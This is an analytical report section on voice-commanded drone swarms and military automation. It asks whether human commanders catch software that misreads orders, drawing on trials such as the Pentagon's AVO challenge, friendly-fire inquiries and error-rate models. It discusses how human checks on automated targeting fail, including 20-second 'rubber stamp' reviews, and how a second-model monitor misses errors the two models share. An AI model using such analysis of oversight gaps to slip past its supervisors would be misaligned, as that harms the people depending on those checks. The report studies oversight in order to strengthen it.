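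In all three experiments with random advice, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. Designers could similarly have the commander tap the farm on a map before the software showed its choice, and have the software warn her if the two differed. That would catch the wrong farm even if she tended to agree with whatever appeared on the screen. It would take a few more seconds and wouldn't help with an exception that she hadn't thought of and the software wasn't designed to handle.

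Tests of how well people monitor swarms often don't measure whether someone would notice that a swarm had misunderstood an order. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), participants watch a seven-second clip of moving drones in four colours and have to report the colour of the one that vanishes. This tests how many objects a person can keep track of, so someone could get a perfect score and still not notice that the whole swarm was circling the wrong farm. The researchers don't intend the task as a model of real drone failures.

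The 2016 experiment with recommended plans comes closest to testing whether people can catch a misunderstood order, because some of the agent's plans conflicted with the commander's intent. It shows that a better display can help people catch such plans. But the participants were judging the agent's recommendations, not its interpretation of something they had said. They also always had a second plan for comparison, and three errors in every eight missions gave them good reason to keep checking.

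None of these experiments measured how often people who speak an order notice in time that software has misread it. An army could test this with 50 commanders who each give 60 orders, two of which the software is set to misread. The 100 misread orders would be enough to estimate the detection rate to within about ten percentage points. The experiment would take several hours of each commander's time. Researchers may prefer machines that are wrong half the time partly because they produce enough errors in shorter sessions.

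## Field trials of machines commanded by voice

Armies and companies have begun testing voice-commanded machines outside the laboratory, with real vehicles and sometimes with military operators. Such trials could measure how often people notice that a machine has misunderstood an order, which the experiments on supervisors didn't do. The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO) challenge is the most ambitious of these trials.

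### The Pentagon's competition

DIU launched the challenge on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, offering up to $100 million in awards for software that takes orders by voice, text or touch. The competition runs in increasingly difficult rounds called sprints, and a company that can't complete one drops out. Successful companies can move straight to contracts for wider use. Breaking Defense reported that the first sprint would start within ten days of selection and that all the sprints together would take about six months.

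Lieutenant General Donovan also set the aim that the person in charge should always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". Knowing why is especially useful for catching misread orders, because a commander who learns that two drones are circling a farm only to film trucks will realise that the software has misread "stop". Evaluators could test the operator's understanding by pausing a trial, asking her what the robot will do when a truck appears, and comparing her answer with the software's task record.

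Published accounts don't mention such a test. ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators ran live tests and assessed whether the software lightened the operator's workload and could integrate different vehicles. Software could do well on both and still misread orders. It could even lighten the workload by skipping questions that would have exposed a mistake.

On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). In late November there was still no public count of misread orders, or of how many the operators noticed.

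Those figures will matter more if the later rounds involve weapons. *Google отказалась от создания системы голосового управления роем БПЛА по заказу Пентагона* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews, relays a Bloomberg report that one of the last stages covers sharing target information and the whole process from "launch to termination". DIU's announcement doesn't specify whether a person must confirm each plan before the vehicles carry it out.

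The companies involved include some of the largest AI developers. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) names SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* adds Palantir and OpenAI. OpenAI's technology would reportedly only translate voice commands. Google withdrew on 11 February after its proposal had succeeded, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Anthropic also applied during a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but CNews reports that the Pentagon turned it down.

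### The US Army's dialogue research

The US Army has studied spoken commands for much longer, and its researchers have published more about what goes wrong. In their first experiments, a hidden person answered for the robot. In a sample dialogue from *Laying Down the Yellow Brick Road* (2017), a participant tells the robot to go forward, and the hidden person replies that the robot doesn't know where or when to stop and needs a distance or an object. The participant gives a distance, but soon asks the robot to move forward without specifying how far, and gets the same reply.

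Freestone expects commanders to learn to give fuller orders once a machine has questioned them. One correction wasn't enough here, but the sample is too short to show what people would learn over weeks of training.

The researchers used the recorded dialogues to train software that could do the hidden person's job. *ScoutBot* (Lukin, Gervits and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that accepts spoken commands in the user's own words and asks for clarification when an instruction is incomplete. The demonstration used a simulated ground robot. *SCOUT* (2024), which describes the collection of dialogues, also lists a version for several robots in a simulated town. It lists a program that classifies what speakers want, too, which researchers connected to a real ground vehicle.

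The Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface (JUDI) grew out of this work. According to *Human-Robot Dialogue Annotation for Multi-Modal Common Ground* (2024), it recognises speech without a cloud connection and works with different kinds of robot. Jamming would therefore not cut it off from its speech recogniser. It can handle simple movement instructions phrased in many ways. However, it has no component for grounding, so it could follow "move forward ten feet" more easily than an order about a farm.

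The same paper describes how JUDI and its forerunners can misinterpret an order. They process a new instruction by *retrieval*, finding a stored instruction that resembles it and using the response attached to that one. This method can lose the sequence of events. "Go to the barrel then take a picture" might match "Take a picture then go to the barrel", which contains the same eight words. The robot would then photograph whatever was in front of it before setting off.

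With an armed robot, the same fault could turn "warn the driver, then fire" into "fire, then warn the driver". The mistake would show up in the plan and in a back brief based on the instruction the software had retrieved, but not in a read-back. The researchers set out to address these limitations in a later system.

An Army field exercise shows how a successful mission can hide problems of this kind. Popular Science's *The military wants their robots to be better listeners* describes how West Point cadets worked with a small drone and a wheeled robot to find an injured person in an urban setting. The cadets used tablets because controlling the robots by speech was still a future goal. Stephen Nogar, an Army researcher, called the mission a success but said the reliability and coordination of the robots' behaviour needed work.

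### Scout AI's Fury

Scout AI's demonstration of its Fury software involved an actual attack. Company footage described by NextGenDefense shows several ground vehicles moving into hidden positions and launching drones to look for a target. One drone then strikes the target while another watches and produces a report. New Atlas also relies on the company for its account.

According to NextGenDefense, the vehicles set out after the system had confirmed the human's orders. This could mean either that Fury stated its plan and waited for a person to approve it, which would be a chance to catch a misread order, or that it only acknowledged the order, as a radio operator does by saying ROGER.

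Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes the operator as "in the loop for supervision", but it also describes software that redirects vehicles and chooses the next actions by itself, which would put the operator on the loop. Colby Adcock, Scout AI's chief executive, claims that Fury "keeps the human at the center", and a Pentagon official described AVO in nearly the same words. It is unclear from this phrase whether the human has to approve a strike or could stop one in time.

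Fury also creates a second opportunity for misunderstanding, because it turns the commander's order into new natural-language instructions that each vehicle's software then has to interpret. A commander who has checked Fury's interpretation of her order still doesn't know whether each vehicle has interpreted its instructions correctly. The advantages of natural language are that people can read the instructions and that vehicles from different manufacturers can receive them in the same form.

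Fury's report after the mission can't replace those checks. If the commander says "find the red vehicle" and the drones attack the wrong red vehicle, a report that they destroyed a red vehicle would still be accurate. She would need to see the images to learn that it wasn't the one she meant.

The Pentagon avoided this problem in a separate experiment on 8 January 2026. One drone led three others in an attack on three simulated tanks, and the contractor Auterion told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. The software had to coordinate the attack but didn't have to work out from a description which tanks the operator meant.

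Breaking Defense reports that another company, Primordial, says it has field-tested voice-operated drones for Army special operators. Primordial also demonstrated its system to reporters. Strachan's *Team Players* calls the company's product Anura. Neither account gives the number of orders or mistakes.

### The Russian system

An October 2026 description of a Russian system is clearer about when the operator can intervene. CNews' *В России создано ПО для голосового управления группой БПЛА*, which relays a report by the state news agency TASS, describes an app that accepts spoken or typed commands for groups of air and ground robots. The software checks whether the robots can perform the task, divides the mission among them and waits for the operator to confirm it manually. The operator can follow the robots' progress, end the task if circumstances change, or give them new targets.

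All of this comes from the developer, an unnamed company at a Russian research and production centre called Ushkuynik. If the description is accurate, the operator can stop a misread order before any vehicle moves. Because the operator confirms the mission after the software has divided it, the screen could show where each robot will go. But CNews doesn't describe the screen, and if it shows only a button, the operator will authorise the mission without checking the interpretation.

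The feasibility check can't confirm that the system understood the order, since a misread order can be just as feasible as the one the commander meant. CNews gives no test results and doesn't describe the conditions in which the developer tried the system.

### One person and more than 100 vehicles

The most detailed measurements of people in field trials come from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms for urban operations. One person used a mixed group of drones and ground robots to search a mock town, respond to simulated threats and secure a target. Earlier American trials were less demanding. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that a Navy trial called SWARM used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, and that another, LOCUST, used choreographed manoeuvres.

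Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They collected data from their team's two trained swarm commanders, who took turns. An algorithm estimated each commander's workload from cognitive, speech, auditory and physical components, which came from recorded measurements, and a visual component, which came from a separate model. The algorithm classified 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates as overload.

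The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. Adams explains in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that periods of high workload typically lasted three to five minutes and came at stressful moments, such as when 29-mile-an-hour winds caused trouble for the drones. Neither commander reported feeling unable to continue. This is good evidence that supervising more than 100 vehicles doesn't have to exhaust a trained person.

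The DARPA OFFSET CCAST swarm provides much weaker evidence about voice control, because its commanders gave orders mainly with handheld controllers in virtual reality. They chose from a library of predefined tactics, such as surveying a building, and could select the building on a three-dimensional model of the town, so the software did not have to interpret a sentence to identify the task or the place. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) also describes how the commander could leave the choice of vehicles to the software, but that is a small part of what an orchestrator has to decide after a spoken order.

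The organisers had also made objects easier to identify than they would be in real operations, where a truck leaving a farm, for example, has no label. Printed tags, similar to barcodes, stood for civilians, enemies and explosive devices, and the robots looked up each tag's meaning in a table.

Even with voice commands, low workload wouldn't show whether the machine had worked well or the commander had missed its mistakes. Adams reports that workload rose while a commander prepared a tactic and dropped once he or she had sent it. It would have dropped in the same way if the swarm had misunderstood, because someone who believes that an order is correct has no reason to keep checking it. Workload would have risen if the commander had noticed the mistake.

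The average also gives little weight to short periods that may matter most. A commander whose drones have trouble flying in high wind is likely to issue new orders quickly and have less time to check them. An army would need to know how many mistakes she misses during those minutes. The visual component came from a model, so the study didn't directly measure the visual effort of spotting one drone over the wrong building.

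The single commander also had help from her team, which prepared mission plans in advance and could test them in simulation, so she only had to press a button to launch one. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the work among five roles. Its commander set the objectives, and a separate operator directed the swarm. The operator could ask the commander what she meant before entering an order. A voice-controlled orchestrator would take over this part of the operator's job.

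| System or trial | Who could confirm or stop the action | Conditions | Published failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVO challenge | Not public | Live tests; details not public | None; results due when the challenge ends |
| JUDI and related Army systems | The speaker, through further instructions | Simulations and real ground robots; simple movement orders | Possible reversal of two steps; no rate given |
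| Fury | A human supervisor; unclear whether the strike needed approval | Company demonstration | None |
| Russian system | The operator, before the start and during the mission | Not stated | None |
| OFFSET, final exercise | The swarm commander, while the vehicles were in contact | Mock town, high wind, broken radio links; mainly handheld controls | Overload in 3.2% of estimates; no rate of misread orders |

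### What a clean record can prove

A developer whose system has never misread an order in trials may simply not have tested it enough. Suppose that the software misreads a share p of orders and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n trials without a misread order is then

P(no misread orders in n trials) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a long clean record is unlikely. Statisticians commonly take the value of p at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time, and treat it as an upper limit on the error rate:

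(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The approximation works well for more than a few dozen trials.

| Trials without a misread order | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 600 | 0.5%, or one order in 200 |

A company's film of one successful mission is weak evidence that its software understands orders reliably. Software that misread half of its orders would still get a single order right half the time, and the company could film another attempt if the first one failed. To show with 95% confidence that its software misreads no more than one order in 200, a developer would need about 600 trials without a mistake, counting every attempt, published or not. A commander who gives 20 orders a day would take a month to give 600.

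A company may also survive a knockout competition by luck. Suppose that ten companies enter software that misinterprets 10% of orders, and that the organisers give each system 20 orders and eliminate any that makes a mistake. Each system has about a 12% chance of a perfect score (0.9²⁰), so there is a 73% chance that at least one gets through despite being no better than the others. The organisers could correct for this by testing the survivors on new orders and publishing every result, including those of the companies that dropped out.

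A trial with a published failure can be more informative than a demonstration without one. If software misreads one of 300 orders, the upper limit on its error rate is about 4.7/300, or 1.6%. That is much stronger evidence of reliability than ten perfect trials.

The trials also have to be independent tests of understanding. If one order sends 100 drones to the right farm, the software has interpreted one order correctly, not 100. If one speaker gives the same order 300 times on a quiet day, the 1% limit applies only to that order under those conditions, and doesn't cover a frightened commander whose radio is breaking up. Evaluators need many different orders and speakers, with the noise and broken radio links they expect in battle. Someone has to record what each speaker meant before the vehicles move, or evaluators may count a drone that follows the wrong truck as a success.

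Even 600 perfect trials wouldn't show whether commanders notice misread orders, because the machine wouldn't have misread any. To test this, evaluators would have to plant errors and apply the same formula to the commanders, with n as the number of errors planted. If the commanders caught all of 60 planted errors in time, the 95% upper limit on the share they miss would be about 5%.

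## Accidents and combat cases

Armed forces have used highly automated weapons in combat for decades. Official inquiries into the worst accidents record what the crews saw, how long they had to act and what they could have stopped. The case closest to a misunderstood order happened in Iraq in April 2003, when an American officer told his crews to ready their launchers and one of the launchers fired.

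### The Patriot and the Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had first studied Patriot in the late 1970s, warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode.

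Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base, killing both airmen. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), reports that the Patriot system sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

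The crew could have waited, and the inquiry concluded that the system would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to engage early and trust the system. This crew also had few other ways to check the classification. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second type of challenge, which all coalition aircraft could answer. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit.

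The missing reply was weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder wouldn't reply either. The inquiry found that the Tornado's transponder had a fault the airmen didn't know about, probably a loss of power.

The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. US Central Command put more weight on the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both inquiries found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement.

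### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before the system fired. Hawley says they kept it in automatic mode but had crews put their launchers on standby. The system could then select a target but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the interceptors killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his ship. Hawley writes that the director either didn't know what the order would do in that mode or forgot under pressure.

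The director thought he was giving the equivalent of EXECUTE TO FOLLOW in radio procedure, but his order had the effect of EXECUTE. A read-back wouldn't have helped, because the crews had heard the order correctly and followed it. A back brief might have helped if it had included the consequence: "Launchers to ready. We are in automatic, so they will fire."

Public accounts of the order differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), summarising Central Command's findings, reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. But NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a repost of an NBC report, reports, quoting the findings, that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that someone violated the procedures for doing so. That wording fits Hawley's version, and he studied the accidents for the Army afterwards,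 so he is probably right on this point.

Central Command and Hawley also disagree about the radar. Central Command says both batteries mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley thinks electromagnetic interference created a false missile track, and the interceptor's own seeker found the jet while searching for that missile.

In either case, the two reports were probably not independent. The Washington Post reports that each made the operators more confident in the other. If each battery shows a false missile on one night in 100 and the errors are independent, both will do so on only one night in 10,000. But if the same jet or interference causes both errors, the second report adds very little evidence of a real missile.

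Operators can abort a Patriot interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. White's father said the missiles destroyed the plane less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch, which left almost no time to reconsider. Central Command announced it would take no disciplinary action.

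### Rare errors among many friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, explained why a system that was seldom wrong could still be dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days of the war, and Patriot crews engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two mistaken shootdowns amount to one per 20,500 sorties. But among the 11 targets the crews engaged, the friendly share was

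2 ÷ (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Hawley doubted that this would be enough without more expertise, since an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Army had reduced its crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft.

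The Army later taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script. This is a reason to train commanders on misread orders they have not seen before, as well as ones they have practised.

### Iran Air Flight 655

People can also misread a machine that is working properly. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reports that the ship's Aegis system had collected accurate sensor data. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. The crew, however, concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter, according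 to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

The first mistake was a crewman's announcement that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. He made it because his equipment had picked up a military transponder code. He had aimed the equipment at the airfield the airliner took off from, which military aircraft also used, and it didn't follow the airliner automatically, so the code may have come from another plane. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

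The second mistake came when the airliner was less than 15 nautical miles away. A crewman who had been reporting its altitude correctly began to report that it was falling. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first of these reports, the captain decided to fire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he made that decision about 3 minutes 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. He could have held fire throughout that time, but the ship had radioed warnings to the aircraft and received no answer.

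Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the altitude mistake probably hadn't changed the outcome. Crowe, who like Fogarty was judging his own navy, placed the principal responsibility on Iran and found no culpable conduct aboard.

Crowe nevertheless recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large shared screen and separating crucial data from the rest. An orchestrator's display could also make crucial data easy to miss. If it correctly shows "weapons: enabled" in a corner, but a sergeant tells the commander that the robot will only park across the road, she is likely to act on what the sergeant said.

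### A strike that people misunderstood without a machine's help

A misunderstanding between people during an American air strike in Afghanistan on 9 June 2014 provides a comparison for cases involving machines. Air Force Times (2014) reconstructs the strike from the official investigation. Six soldiers had climbed a ridge to fire back at insurgents, but word of this didn't properly reach their commander or the air controller beside him. The crew of a B-1B bomber saw muzzle flashes on the ridge. The controller told them that friendly troops wore infrared strobes and asked whether they could see any. "Negative IR strobes," the crew replied. The bomber later dropped two bombs on the ridge, killing all six soldiers, five American and one Afghan.

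The answer was true but useless, because the bomber's targeting pod couldn't detect infrared strobes. In probability terms,

P(no strobes seen | friendly) = P(no strobes seen | enemy) = 1

so the reply should not have changed anyone's estimate of who was on the ridge. Everyone involved believed that the pod could see the strobes, according to the investigation that CBS News' *Why were five U.S. soldiers killed by an American bomber in Afghanistan?* obtained. The crew also had night-vision goggles, but the strobes were out of their range.

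A change in the stated distance could have exposed the mistake. The controller first said the target was 150 metres from friendly troops, but said 300 metres when he authorised the strike. The crew didn't ask why the figure had changed, although the bombs didn't fall until 21 minutes later.

The investigator, Major General Jeffrey Harrigian, called the deaths avoidable and faulted both the ground team and the aircrew. The ground commander disputes this. He and other survivors blame the use of an aircraft that couldn't detect their strobes. The Army's special operations chief cleared two of the soldiers the investigation had criticised, as The Washington Times (2014) reports. A few days later, the Air Force said its crew's mistakes had not directly caused the deaths, according to The Washington Times (2015).

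These people shared a language and much of their training, and they could ask each other questions. The controller asked a sensible one. An orchestrator's query, "Is the farm clear of friendly troops?", could get an equally confident and worthless answer from someone watching a camera feed that can't show those troops. But the case can't provide a human error rate to compare with a machine's, because that would require a count of the air strikes in which people understood each other.

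### Lavender and the 20-second check

Lavender is software that the Israeli military has used to identify suspected militants in Gaza as targets. The main claims about it come from Israeli intelligence sources who spoke to the publications +972 and Local Call in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). According to a summary in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without examining the intelligence behind them. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said that people usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. According to +972, Lavender was wrong 10% of the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

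If these claims are correct, the check could catch very few errors. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 95 of those 100 are men. Checking their sex removes five people and lowers the error rate from 10% to about 9.5%. Spending two minutes on the same check would give the same result.

The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that the software's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it says that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that both accounts agree that the software does the initial screening, but differ on what happens next. An army can require a full examination while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on it. Neither the anonymous sources'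 accounts nor the military's denial is enough to establish how often that happened.

### Cases from 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American Tomahawk missile struck a primary school in Minab. At least 168 people died, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The US military was using Maven, a targeting platform in which Anthropic's Claude, an LLM, helped rank targets. Sources briefed on the preliminary findings said that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that didn't show the school. Members of Congress asked whether a person had verified the target, and were still waiting for an official explanation in late March.

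In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and others familiar with the campaign who blame the analysts who compiled the target list. Reviewers would normally have checked the target again in the last day or two before the strike, but they had little reason to doubt the list unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. As with the two Patriot batteries, a second check based on the same faulty information did little to catch the error. This reporting doesn't show that the LLM misread an instruction.

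American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, or one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long each target was reviewed, because many people can review targets at once and planners had chosen some of them long before. But critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace human checks (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

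Operators could not supervise a Russian drone after launching it in an attack on 6 July 2026. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and that Ukrainian investigators found no radio in the wreckage. According to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, human operators sent the drone towards a petrol station, and its software then chose what to attack, probably propane tanks. The drone missed and exploded nearby. An expert called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians.

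The drone may have interpreted its task as its operators intended, because investigators found that its developers had trained it to recognise fuel tanks. Without the operators' account of what they wanted, nobody can tell whether it misunderstood them or missed its target.

### How far the comparison goes

| Case | Mistaken belief | Time available | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
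| Tornado, 2003 | A missile is attacking the battery | About 1 minute | The missing codes, a better link to headquarters, or waiting |
| F/A-18, 2003 | "Ready" will not cause a launch | Seconds after the order | A warning that ready launchers would fire |
| Iran Air, 1988 | A fighter is descending towards the ship | 3 minutes 40 seconds | A display of whether the aircraft was climbing |
| Afghanistan, 2014 | No visible strobes means enemy troops | 21 minutes | Knowing the pod's limits, or querying the two distances |
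| Minab, 2026 | The building is still a military site | Probably a day or more | Newer satellite images or an internet search |

More time didn't reliably prevent these mistakes. The bomber crew had about 20 times as long as the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado, but nobody used that time to check the belief about the strobes. Extra minutes wouldn't help a commander much either if the screen didn't show how the robot had understood "stop".

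The F/A-18 case is closest to the farm order because the error was about what an order would do. In the others, people were wrong about an aircraft, a ridge or a building. But no software interpreted the director's words in the F/A-18 case either. Patriot's automatic mode followed a fixed rule, so training could have taught the director that "ready" meant "fire". An LLM might turn the same word into different tasks in different contexts, which would make its mistakes harder to learn in advance.

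The Patriot crews and the captain of the Vincennes also believed that they would be attacked if they waited. A commander who orders her vehicles to watch a farm will often have time to inspect the task before they set off, though she may not have time once a truck moves.

Inquiries also study failures, since no board is convened when an operator recognizes a false missile alert and holds fire. These cases can therefore show how supervision fails but not how often it works.

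### The missing case

None of these accidents involved software that misread a spoken order. No public report of such an accident has turned up, though one may still have happened. In late 2026, orchestrators that accept ordinary speech were mostly in trials and competitions, and no army has published how many spoken orders its machines have carried out in combat. Without that number, nobody can use the lack of reported accidents to work out an upper limit on the error rate.

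Secrecy makes the record harder to interpret. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. Central Command took 20 months to release a summary of the F/A-18 investigation, and the summary didn't explain why the operators made their mistake. Central Command released the 2014 report only in heavily redacted form, according to Stars and Stripes. All these accidents killed friendly troops, whose families were pressing for answers. An army could much more easily keep quiet about a drone that flew to the wrong place and returned without hurting anyone.

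If machines had misunderstood 20 spoken orders in combat, and each case independently had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be a 36% chance that none became public.

Investigators could also mistake a misread order for a human error. If a robot misreads an order and fires on a truck at the southern farm, they may find "southern farm" in its task record beside the commander's approval and conclude that she chose the wrong place. To trace the error to the software, they would need the recording of her voice, the transcript, the screen she saw and her own account of what she meant.

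## How the risk of a misread order grows in combat

Nobody knows how common misread orders are in combat, but a simple model with invented numbers can show what makes them more dangerous there.

Suppose the software misreads a fraction p of orders and the commander catches a fraction d of those in time. The fraction that gets past her is p(1 − d), so over n orders

average number of unnoticed misreadings = n × p × (1 − d)

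P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

Suppose a machine has a 2% chance of misreading each order, and the commander has a 70% chance of catching each misreading. Over 200 orders, or ten days at 20 a day, she will miss 1.2 misreadings on average and has a 70% chance of missing at least one. If a heavy workload cuts her chance of catching each misreading to 40%, the average doubles to 2.4 and the chance of missing at least one rises to 91%, even though the software is no worse.

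Fighting probably makes both values worse at once, because the noise that confuses the software comes when the commander has least time to check. Suppose a quarter of her 200 orders come during fighting. In quiet periods, the software misreads 1% of orders and she catches 80% of those. Under fire, it misreads 5% and she catches 40%. Averaged over all her orders, p is still 2% and d is still 70%, so the formula gives 1.2 misread orders that she fails to catch. The true average is 1.8, of which 1.5 come from the 50 orders she gives under fire. An army therefore has to measure both values in the conditions where they are worst, rather than just multiply two averages from its tests.

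A low error rate can also produce many errors if there are enough orders. At the original rates, a thousand commanders who each give 20 orders a day would together miss 120 misreadings a day. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that a weapon with a 1-in-10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces could attack them hundreds of times in a campaign with millions of encounters.

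### One misread order, many machines

If each of the 200 orders tasks 20 machines, an average of 24 machines will get the wrong task without anyone noticing (200 × 20 × 0.006). The average would be the same if the commander gave 4,000 separate orders to single machines at the same error rate, but the errors would then affect one machine at a time instead of groups of 20.

| | 4,000 orders to one machine each | 200 orders to 20 machines each |
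|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongly tasked machines | 24 | 24 |
| Chance of none | Practically zero | 30% |
| Chance of 60 or more | Less than one in a billion | 12% |

With separate orders, the total will be between about 14 and 34 machines roughly 95% of the time. Shared orders can only give a total of zero or a multiple of 20. They make the commander more likely to get through the ten days without a misread order, but also far more likely to have 60 machines doing the wrong thing.

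This comparison overstates the case for separate orders, because nobody could check 4,000 orders as carefully as 200. Sharing orders gives the commander up to 20 times as long to check each one, which might raise d and reduce the average number of errors, but the worst outcomes would still involve more machines than with separate orders.

Software that interprets many separate orders can also misread them all in the same way. If an update makes an orchestrator more likely to read "stop" as permission to shoot, the risk rises for every platoon that uses it. Scharre contrasts this with human mistakes, which tend to be idiosyncratic, and considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make exactly the same mistake.

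Soldiers who decide separately are less likely to all misread an order the same way, but soldiers under one commander can share his mistake, as the Light Brigade did under Lord Lucan. Lucan's mistake affected only the men under his command, whereas a software fault can affect units that have no contact with each other.

A shared fault can stop machines from working instead of causing an attack. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* describes a US Navy exercise in May 2025 with 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, which made them a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews spent the night towing them to shore.

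Buying language models from different companies may protect an army from shared errors less than expected. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of models from three companies had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match.

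Neither result comes from military orders, but both matter for using a second model to catch misread orders. Suppose both models read every order and the software warns the commander when they disagree. If each misreads 2% of orders and their errors are independent, the second will correctly read about 98% of the orders that the first misreads, so the warning will catch nearly all of them. But if the second model also misreads half of those orders, and chooses the same wrong task as the first in 60% of those cases, the warning will miss 30% of the first model's errors (0.5 × 0.6).

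*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models may agree often simply because some questions are easy and others hard for all of them. When models misread an order in the same way, the remedy depends on the reason. A model with different training might catch a flaw the others share. But if the order is ambiguous, for example because two farms fit it equally well, asking the commander will help and adding another model won't.

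### Stopping the machine in time

A commander who notices a misread order while the machine is acting must also stop it before it does harm. She can do so only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit < time until harm

All these times run from the first visible sign of the error, and transmission includes the machine's own delay in responding.

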